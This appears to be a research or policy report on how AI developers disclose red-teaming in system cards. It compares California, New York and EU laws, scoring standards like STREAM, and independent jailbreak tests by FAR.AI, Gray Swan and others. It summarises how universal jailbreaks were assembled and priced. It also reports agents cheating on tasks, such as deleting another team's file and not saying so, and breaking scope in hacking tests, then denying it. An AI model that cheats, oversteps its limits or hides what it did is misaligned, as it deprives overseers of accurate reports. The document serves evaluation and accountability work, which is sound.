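Another provision could matter more for red-teaming than the reporting rules. It bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time. Suppose a company writes that testers found no universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards, but omits that they found one in an earlier campaign and never retested the fix. The statement could be literally true and still mislead. The threat of a penalty might lead companies to add such context, or lead their lawyers to make the wording vaguer.

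New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, but its duties do not apply until 1 January 2027. The bill that the state legislature approved in June 2025 would have gone further on testing by requiring developers to keep records of their tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Those records would have covered much of what system cards leave out, even if only investigators ever saw them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the Act close to California's law and created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee the Act.

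Transformer reported in December 2026 that Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI before it, none of which had become law.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the three laws that explicitly requires adversarial testing. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must do this testing and document it. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk.

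The Code of Practice explains how a provider can meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act and show by other means that it complies. METR quotes a measure that requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

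Under the Code, a company sends a "Safety and Security Model Report" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts the model on the market. If it is acting in good faith, it can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must describe the evaluations, their results, and the access and resources that internal and external evaluators had. It must also include any available reports from external evaluators. A company that used no external evaluators must justify that, for instance by showing that it looked for qualified ones and couldn't find any.

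The public gets much less information. Signatories publish a summary only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A European official may therefore know how long Apollo or SecureBio had to test a model, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the model does not.

The Code may already have influenced what companies publish. Google called its October document a "Safety & Security Report", and its main chapters cover weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess. Google's own framework also includes these risks, so the match doesn't prove that the Code shaped the report. If it did, that could help explain why the report's robustness section has no heading for prompt injection, which is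 not one of the four.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Applies from January 2027 | In force; the Commission can fine providers since August 2026 |
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same | Systemic-risk models, usually over 10^25 operations |
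| Adversarial testing | No explicit mention; summary of risk assessments and results | Much the same | Providers must do it and document it |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Much the same | Their access, resources and available reports, or a reason for having none |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Much the same | Broad in the public summary, very few in the official report |
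| Who receives the report | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Deadline | Deployment | Deployment | Market release, with up to 15 business days' grace for the full version |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Budgets, graders and tallies

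None of the three regimes requires a company to publish the attack budget, the grader's identity or error rate, or a full count of successful and failed attacks. A company could satisfy the American laws with a summary saying that experts had tested the model extensively and found the remaining risk acceptable, if that were true.

The European Code comes closest, because the AI Office learns what resources the evaluators had. It also receives at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can review some of the grader's decisions themselves. But if 1 per cent of attacks succeeded, a random sample of five would include a success only about one time in 20. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would usually need to for red-team results.

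Legislators have reasons to be cautious about writing such details into law. A requirement to report the number of attempts might suit the tests of 2024 but not an automated attacker that rewinds the conversation whenever the safeguards block it. Some details would also help attackers. But a law could require companies to state the budget, grader and tally in whatever form suits the test, without prescribing a method, and it would stay useful much longer.

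### What the laws would have changed

California's law would have made the biggest difference to timing. If it had applied in 2025, and if the models were above the computing threshold, Google could not lawfully have waited three weeks to publish a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI could not have waited six weeks for Grok 4. Calling a model a preview would not have justified a delay, because under the law a model is deployed once its developer makes it available for others to use. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", but under the law that would have depended on how many computing operations were used to train it. OpenAI has not published that number, so outsiders can't tell whether the model would have qualified.

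It is harder to tell whether Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon was on time. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Argon's first users were defenders, and Kovacs reports that the model found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Searching for flaws in other people's software looks more like using a model than evaluating it, which would mean Google's report was due when the defenders got access. Google may have published the required summary by then, but its list doesn't show when each card first appeared, only when it was last updated. Google could also argue that the early programme was mainly an evaluation.

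The law would have done less to prevent thin reports. Google would have had to add a summary of its risk assessments to the six-page Gemini 2.5 Pro card, but a few paragraphs might have been enough to comply. The Gemini 3.5 Flash card, published after the law took effect, explains how Google assessed the most serious risks, though mostly by reference to another model.

The penalties are also very uneven. California's maximum fine for a late report is $1 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so it takes in that much roughly every 90 seconds. The fine would hardly matter to Alphabet, although the embarrassment of a lawsuit from the state's attorney general might. The European maximum for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion, but it applies to a report that the public mostly can't read.

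## How do the reports fare when outsiders score them?

The law lets companies decide most of what goes in a report, so outside researchers have drawn up their own lists of what companies should disclose or do, and scored companies against them. None of these studies measures how well system cards describe red-teaming. The most careful one covers a related kind of test, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions about chemistry and biology.

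### What a complete report would contain

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting such tests, with 28 criteria in six categories. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". They complained that companies cite test results to support important claims about a model's risk but often leave out basic facts about how they ran the tests.

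| Category | Criteria | Example of what a report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | What score would show that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Whether anyone compared an automated grader with people |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Which safeguards were active |
| Model performance | 3 | How many times the company ran the test, and how uncertain the score is |
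| Baseline performance | 5 | How well human experts did |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the company's conclusion |

Elicitation means getting a model to do its best, for example by giving it better prompts, tools or more computing time. Some criteria are alternatives to each other, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 normally apply to any one test.

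A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for also meeting all or most of its other requirements. For example, a report can earn half a point by stating whether the model's test score is strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For the full point, the company must also give and justify the score ranges that would count as evidence. It must also disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test, because a company that has seen the score can always pick a threshold that the model passes.

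A company gets no credit for details that appear only outside the report, even in a public document, because readers should have all the evidence in one place. This would count against Google, which often refers readers of one card to another.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to address companies' likely objections in advance. They consulted 23 outside experts, including some at frontier AI companies, and changed or removed criteria that people considered too sensitive. A company can withhold a dangerous detail without losing credit if it shares the detail with an independent body, such as a government testing institute, that vouches for it. They also wanted to keep the extra work small, and when they wrote sample answers, many took only a few sentences.

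### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed and colleagues, all three of whom had helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the 27 June 2025 version of the Gemini report, not the much-criticised six-page card from April. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and the companies wrote them before STREAM existed, so they could not have tailored the reports to its criteria.

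For most tests, two analysts separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one analyst did this for the Gemini report, because time was short. All three researchers then met to resolve disagreements, by majority vote in a few cases. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams, considered any objections before finalizing the scores, and published the details in files accompanying the paper.

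The scores were low. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test, on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's met at most 5 of 19.

The three reports score better when their best passages are combined. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report partly met the standard, and for eight, at least one fully met it. This suggests that companies could improve a lot by copying one another. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for its virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

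Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was roughly level on the other three. The virology comparison was unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers can learn much more about the danger from the expert scores than from a comparison with an older Gemini.

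No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them and suggest why companies might hold back:

| Missing from all three reports | Possible reason for omitting it | Reed and colleagues' answer |
|---|---|---|
| A sample question | It might reveal something dangerous or end up in training data | Black out the dangerous parts; one question carries little risk |
| Full details of elicitation | They might help attackers or competitors | Let an independent body check them |
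| What results would have changed the conclusion | The company weighs all the evidence together | Publish indicative results without promising to be bound by them |

The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. Anthropic reported results from 33 private questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

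Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and called for similar studies of later releases. Nobody appears to have published such a study of a 2026 report, so it is unclear how many of the seven gaps remain.

### What carries over to red-teaming

STREAM excludes red-teaming, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that following it would not be enough for a report on a red-team exercise. It still overlaps considerably with the eight facts that a reader needs about an attack.

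| Fact about a red-team test | Closest STREAM requirement |
|---|---|
| Version and active safeguards | Both |
| Attacker's goal | The threat and the ability that the test concerns |
| Attacker's skill, access and instructions | None |
| Methods | Elicitation techniques |
| Attack budget | Number of runs |
| Grader | Who or what graded, how, and whether anyone checked the grading |
| Stopping rule and tally | Scores and their uncertainty, but no stopping rule |
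| Changes after the test | None |

The scores themselves can't be applied to red-teaming disclosures. A company may document one kind of test carefully and another badly, so Google's 5 out of 19 is no evidence of how well it described its attacks on Gemini.

The finding about elicitation is more useful. Testers who make little effort to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them, and testers who make little effort to break its safeguards will overestimate how strong they are, so readers need to know what the testers tried. OpenAI's Astra card has the same weakness in its two jailbreak tests.

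Red-teaming disclosures can also omit what result would have changed the company's conclusion. A company that reports a 2 per cent attack success rate and then releases the model should say what rate would have stopped the release. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the test could have affected the decision.

The criteria with no close equivalent in red-teaming mostly depend on every model getting the same questions. Human experts can take a virology exam to provide a score for comparison, but there is no human score for resisting jailbreaks. A fixed test also has a number of questions set in advance, whereas an adaptive attacker decides when to stop.

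### Grading companies instead of reports

Two better-known indexes grade companies on a much wider range of subjects. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The indicators range from training data to environmental impact, so disclosures about risks and safeguards are only part of a company's score.

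Companies averaged 40 out of 100 on Stanford University's transparency index. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls this a significant fall from the year before. Part of the fall may reflect changes to the index, because Stanford made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney. These two scored 14 each and disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them, according to a longer article with the same title from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. Without these two companies, the average would have been about 45.

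Such scores also go out of date quickly. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) assessed xAI's Grok 3. By the time the index came out in December 2025, xAI had published its card for Grok 4, which was thin but included jailbreak results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades what companies do about safety as well as what they disclose. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and arranged it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall grade.

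| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | D− |

Risk assessment is the area most relevant to red-teaming. Its six indicators cover tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the company's tests, outside testing before release, and bug bounties. None of them covers the success rate, budget or grader of an attack. The area counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so improving it by a whole letter grade would raise a company's overall score by only 0.17 points on a scale that runs to 4.3.

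The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. The institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned an independent review of its safety tests. In such a review, outsiders examine whether the company ran its own tests properly and interpreted them fairly, rather than testing the model themselves. An Illinois law will require something close to this from 2028. Large developers will have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks, and they will have to publish a redacted version of the report.

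The companies' bug bounties differ in what they reward. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to work on all five of its biology questions. Both required participants to sign confidentiality agreements, which may prevent those who succeed from publishing their results. xAI's bounty covers ordinary security flaws and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour, so it does not pay for jailbreaks.

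### What companies disclosed when somebody asked

The institute also sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, and some of their answers fill gaps in their system cards.

| Question about outside testing | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Longest continuous access before release | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks |
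| Payment | Offered to all testers, though some decline | Paid |
| Who decides what goes in the card | OpenAI has the final say | Google DeepMind has the final say |
| Timing | After broad use inside the company | Not specified |

OpenAI said that it agrees on some excerpts with testers and shows them its own summaries before publication to check the facts. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from before a model's release, but they can publish freely about tests they run on the released model. This helps explain why the testers' caveats in the later Astra card are so frank, though OpenAI could still have left them out. OpenAI also said that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private, so a result missing from a card isn't always the company's choice.

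The answer about timing also matters, because outsiders can't protect a company from a model that misbehaves internally if they finish testing only after the company is using the model widely. A reader of the system card would normally assume that "pre-deployment" testing came before any serious use.

None of this information would help an attacker, and OpenAI and Google could have included it in their cards in a few lines. They gave it to the institute, which suggests that at least some omissions come from habit rather than a need for secrecy.

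### Can readers compare the cards?

Campsie and colleagues, who made their trading cards for the newsletter Free Systems in September 2026, approached the problem from a reader's point of view. They found that some of the 22 documents they collected concentrate on what the model can do, while others devote much more space to safety tests or the decision to release it. The number of measurements reported ranges from a handful to dozens.

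The lengths vary just as widely. The 22 documents total 476,000 words, but they would total about 675,000 if each were as long as the average system card in the collection. At least seven must therefore be other kinds of documents, which are generally much shorter. A reader comparing two models may have a book-length document about one and only a short document about the other.

Even when two companies report the same test, they may use different subsets of its tasks, give the model different tools, or let it reason for different lengths of time. Campsie and colleagues also point out that replacing a test that has become too easy prevents comparison with older models, as happened when OpenAI dropped jailbreak prompts that all its models handled safely.

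By the end of November, the Free Systems site had 28 cards from nine companies. Its card for Astra opens with a capability score of 99 and results on games and mathematics. Astra's resistance to jailbreaks would be much harder to reduce to one number, because it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets.

Missing details are a problem well beyond safety tests. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, an automated survey of published benchmark results, finds that 78 per cent of them omit at least one detail of the setup needed to repeat the test. The two most common omissions are the limit on the model's output length and the settings that control word selection, such as temperature, which can change how often a persistent attacker succeeds. The survey may miss details that a company published elsewhere, but its finding suggests that poor reporting of red-teaming is partly a general habit in AI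 research.

### What the scores can't show

A company earns points on a reporting checklist for stating a fact, whether or not the fact is reassuring. Suppose one company hires a single tester for an afternoon, who tries to jailbreak the model 40 times and fails each time, and the company describes all of this in its card. A second company has 30 experts attack its model for two months, fixes what they find and has them try again, but writes only that "extensive red-teaming found no universal jailbreak". The first company would score higher on the checklist.

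The first company would get the much higher score, and in one sense it should, because its readers can work out that 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 7.5 per cent per attempt, and conclude that the test was weak. But somebody who saw only the scores might choose the first company's model, even though the second company's is probably safer. McCaslin and colleagues write that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", and that nobody should use STREAM directly to judge whether a model is safe.

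Adding up the points would create another problem, because STREAM weights every criterion equally. A report would lose as many points for not identifying the model version tested as for not predicting how the next model will perform. Reed and colleagues largely avoid this problem by showing the result for each criterion, which is also more useful to a company that wants to improve.

The AI Safety Index tries to judge the quality of the work as well as the reporting, but it relies mostly on what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. The index's definition of a C in risk assessment combines partial tests, little outside input and serious harms that are "mostly controlled". A company could do well on one of these and badly on another, and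 readers couldn't tell which from the grade.

Some of the index's indicators have little to do with safety testing. The ten for information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute is open about its views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's press release, in which its chair, Max Tegmark, said that "AI companies are sprinting toward a cliff". The outside panel limits the institute's influence over the grades, but the institute chose the indicators and the panel.

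The index also contains inconsistencies, which are a reason for caution about small differences in score. The main table gives OpenAI a C, while the text below it gives a C+ for the same score of 2.28. In its summary, the institute praises Meta for bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors", but the evidence sheet describes Meta's bounty as restricted to privacy and security issues. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, readers also can't see how much the experts disagreed. Such problems might explain the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not the larger one between Anthropic and Mistral.

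People who score reports also disagree over what counts as enough detail. In the AI Safety Index, the evidence on elicitation is mostly a list of techniques each company mentions, such as giving the model tools or testing a version that doesn't refuse. STREAM requires a detailed description of those techniques for full credit. A card could therefore look strong on elicitation in the Index but incomplete under STREAM.

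If companies start writing their reports to earn points, the scores will probably rise faster than the quality of the tests. McCaslin and colleagues tried to make it harder to earn credit with vague language by asking specific questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. But these questions can't expose a company that describes a rigged test in convincing detail. They mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, as a warning about companies supplying the evidence for their own safety claims. The deception came to light after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road.

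## Do independent attacks bear out what the cards claim?

An independent attack is one made on the released product by people the developer didn't choose. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, ran the same attacks against flagship models from four companies. It estimated that finding a universal jailbreak would cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

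### How FAR.AI put a price on a jailbreak

These figures come from *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), which collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. The targets were 360 dangerous requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber.

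Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed that stage, on all 72. They called an attack universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the 72.

The headline price is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they produced. Grok 4.5 had 63, which implies total spending of about $3,700. For a model with none, Timm and colleagues used the reasoning behind the rule of three and assumed the largest number of universal jailbreaks their search could plausibly have missed. This gives a minimum price of about $14,200, which is the same for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, where random search also found none. The minimum depends on how far FAR.AI searched, so it can't be used to rank the models that resisted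 the attacks.

Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who saves money by dropping weak candidates early and stopping at the first universal jailbreak. Under this method, which allows for near-duplicates, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok's four vulnerable domains and $307 to $581 for Gemini's. The models ranked in the same order under every setting they tried, but the ranking of the domains changed. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain, at $24, in FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, but the most expensive of the four under this second method.

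Both prices cover only the use of the model, for an attacker who has little skill but already has FAR.AI's toolkit. An expert would normally need to try only two or three candidate attacks, since 385 of the 500 that the red-teamer chose were universal against Grok and 231 were universal against Gemini. None of the 500 worked against Fable 5 or Sol.

FAR.AI used a very large but fixed set of attacks, which it had prepared in advance. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, and acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the strongest models. That omission matters for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of it, but the UK AI Security Institute found one before release with six hours of expert work, which would cost $3,000 even at $500 an hour. OpenAI said it had fixed that jailbreak by launch, so the two results are compatible, but the $14,000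 floor clearly doesn't apply to every kind of attacker.

FAR.AI's grader also missed 23.6 per cent of the successful attacks in a sample of 600 human-labelled answers, and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of the failed ones. If it missed that share for every attack, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98 per cent of requests to score 75. The counts for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The effect on the strong models' counts is unknown. The sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none was a real success, so the grader's miss rate on those models couldn't be measured. The sample had no answers from Fable 5 or Sol.

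### Could a reader have predicted the ranking?

Timm and colleagues put each of the 360 requests to the models ten times without a jailbreak. Sol and Gemini each gave harmful help with only one request, so a simple refusal rate would not have distinguished them.

| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that succeeded within ten tries | 0 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 1 of 360 | 15 of 360 |
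| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 0 | 0 | 18 | 63 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | 0 | 0 | 231 | 385 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 | $278 | $58 |

Another outside ranking has the same models at the top and bottom. In August, the network security company F5 (2026) added 16 models to its own leaderboard. Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

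**Claude Fable 5.** FAR.AI's result was broadly consistent with Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic's bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which is close to the claim FAR.AI tested. But Anthropic withdrew the model in June, when the US government imposed export controls after a reported jailbreak. According to F5, it returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of Anthropic's tests. FAR.AI tested the model two weeks later, so its result doesn't show how the version described in the June card would have performed.

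OpenAI called the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 Sol launch its "most robust yet", a claim that compares them only with OpenAI's own earlier safeguards. FAR.AI's test result is consistent with that claim but couldn't confirm an improvement, because GPT-5.5 had already scored zero.

**Gemini 3.1 Pro.** Nearly half of an expert's prepared attacks were universal against this model. The closest comparison is Google's May card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which relied partly on Google's tests of 3.1 Pro. The card's short account of red-teaming would not lead a reader to expect this result.

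**Grok 4.5.** The near-zero jailbreak rates in xAI's 2025 card for Grok 4 would have suggested that Grok 4.5 ranked near the top, the opposite of what FAR.AI found. xAI had published little newer information, since its fuller documentation began with Grok 4.6. Newer versions also aren't always safer. Compared with Grok 4.3, Grok 4.5 eliminated ten universal jailbreaks in biology but had as many or more in each of the other domains.

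The amount that companies disclosed about attacks was therefore a better guide to robustness than the scores they reported. That makes sense, because a company that works hard on its safeguards has more to describe. But the comparison covers only four models, and if disclosure and robustness were unrelated, the two most forthcoming companies would still take the top two places one time in six.

The four might have looked the same to a reader who saw only the biology results. Each company's system blocked at least 80 per cent of plain biology requests before the model wrote anything. Google's system blocked almost nothing in the other domains, and xAI's blocked little outside biology and chemistry. These filters can't fully explain the results, because Sol resisted attacks in chemistry even though OpenAI's system rarely blocked chemistry requests at that stage.

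In FAR.AI's test, Anthropic's system blocked every plain request in all five domains. The test contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would also get a perfect result. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests, including under common attacks, and whether they still answer harmless ones.

### What Gray Swan's tracker adds

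On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, with 17 benchmarks and results for 78 models. The benchmark that attracted the most attention measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using the same 25 scenarios for every model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

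| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI's September card for GPT-6 Astra had given earlier evidence of this. In OpenAI's tests, Astra overstepped its limits far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, an outside evaluator, caught Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of Sol, so a good result against jailbreaks doesn't show whether an agent will follow the rules.

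A reader could therefore have expected OpenAI's newer models to cheat less than its older ones. Readers could not use the cards to compare OpenAI's models with Google's or xAI's, because each company built its own scenarios. In the tracker, models from the same company can also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released less than three months apart, have rates of 62.8 and 8.0 per cent.

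Small gaps in the table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, and the low end is just above Astra's rate. Models with similar averages can also behave very differently. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest scores 8 per cent, and so does one that cheats 8 per cent of the time in every scenario. A company that uses agents only for work like those two scenarios would see far more cheating from the first model.

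A low rate on ordinary tasks may not hold on harder ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute published results from hacking tests, where it counted agents as cheating if they left the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models did so and most would not admit it when asked. The institute used an automated monitor that may have missed some cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds.

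Google does much better on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection, where Faisal reports that its newest models were among the strongest. The robustness headings in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report omit prompt injection, which shows that limited disclosure can hide strengths as well as weaknesses.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. These contests test the models under the same conditions against attackers who adapt. In the contest of 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8 per cent of these broke a model's safeguards. The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, broke any model's safeguards, so a company could hire ten of the others and truthfully report that ten red-teamers had found nothing.

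Gray Swan keeps its test items private so they stay out of training data, but this secrecy also prevents readers from checking them. It pays for the public tests itself, according to Faisal, under a written policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private tests to AI developers and advertises them in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Companies that have bought its tests or trained on its attacks may have an advantage in its rankings.

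### Why a later jailbreak may not contradict the card

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. SC Media reports that within a day, at least three groups said they had jailbroken it. NeuralTrust needed three messages to get instructions for making a Molotov cocktail, and Tenable needed four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model 13.6 per cent for safety, or 57.1 per cent after adding a basic safety prompt.

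These results look bad given OpenAI's 5,000 hours of red-teaming. But GPT-5's StrongReject scores in the same card were about the same as those of older models, so there was little reason to expect it to be much harder to break.

The Molotov cocktail instructions also don't show that the 5,000 hours of testing failed. Such instructions are easy to find elsewhere, and OpenAI put its strongest safeguards around biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that his team broke every system it tested, but that biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. A company's claim that its biology safeguards are hard to break can therefore be true even if someone gets a Molotov cocktail recipe from its model.

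Tests can also differ in what they count as a successful attack. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 91 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.8, while FAR.AI tested the same model and found no universal ones. Both can be right, because Hall counts attacks that work on only a few requests, which fall far below FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak. Hall found 11 that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, an improvement that FAR.AI's test could not have shown because it had already found none on Opus 4.8.

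The outsiders may also have attacked something different from what the cards describe. SPLX's scores rose more than fourfold with one added prompt. Rankings also go out of date quickly. Grok 4.5 entered F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* at the bottom, and a few releases later Grok 4.7 High stood third.

These explanations can become excuses. If a company reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in a domain, and an outsider finds one in the same version with the same safeguards, its testing was too weak to support the impression the report gave.

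### What a sound check would need

To check a card's claims, outside testers have to attack the configuration it describes, which is difficult when a company can change a filter overnight without renaming the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers on how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. Until such methods are routine, testers can at least record the dates, version and interface they tested, and ask the company what has changed since it wrote the card.

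Independent testers should also score each attack twice, by the company's definition of success and by their own. A common severity scale would make this easier. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy.

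For models as strong as Fable 5, an independent check needs skilled attackers who can adapt, work to a stated budget and have played no part in the company's own tests. It also needs a grader that works on those models' answers. Since real successes are rare, testers could mix known harmful answers into the transcripts and count how many the grader catches. They could also run harmless requests under the same conditions, which would show how much of the model's robustness comes from refusing legitimate work.

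An outside test can check a claim only if some result would show it to be false. Finding a jailbreak would not disprove OpenAI's statement that a set of safeguards is its "most robust yet", because earlier safeguards might have been worse. Anthropic's report of no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours is much easier to check. Another team could spend 1,000 hours attacking the same version, and if it found a universal jailbreak within ten hours, readers would have reason to give the original result less weight.

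## What should a minimum disclosure contain, and what may be withheld?

Many accounts of red-teaming don't give other testers both a result and a testing budget to check. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes many campaigns as private, with "only terse system card summaries" that give outsiders little or no chance of repeating the work.

Several groups have proposed lists of what evaluators should publish, but most had benchmarks in mind. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that open-ended red-teaming, unlike a benchmark, changes as testers discover new attacks. A list designed for benchmarks may therefore leave out how long the attacker kept trying and what the attacker learned.

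### What the existing proposals cover

Staufer and colleagues designed their audit cards for every kind of evaluation, including red-teaming. An audit card can be a separate document or a section of a system card. In it, evaluators report who did the testing, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how independent they were, and who reviewed the work. They also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The checklist includes details seldom found in system cards, such as how much time each tester committed and whether a confidentiality agreement limited what they could publish.

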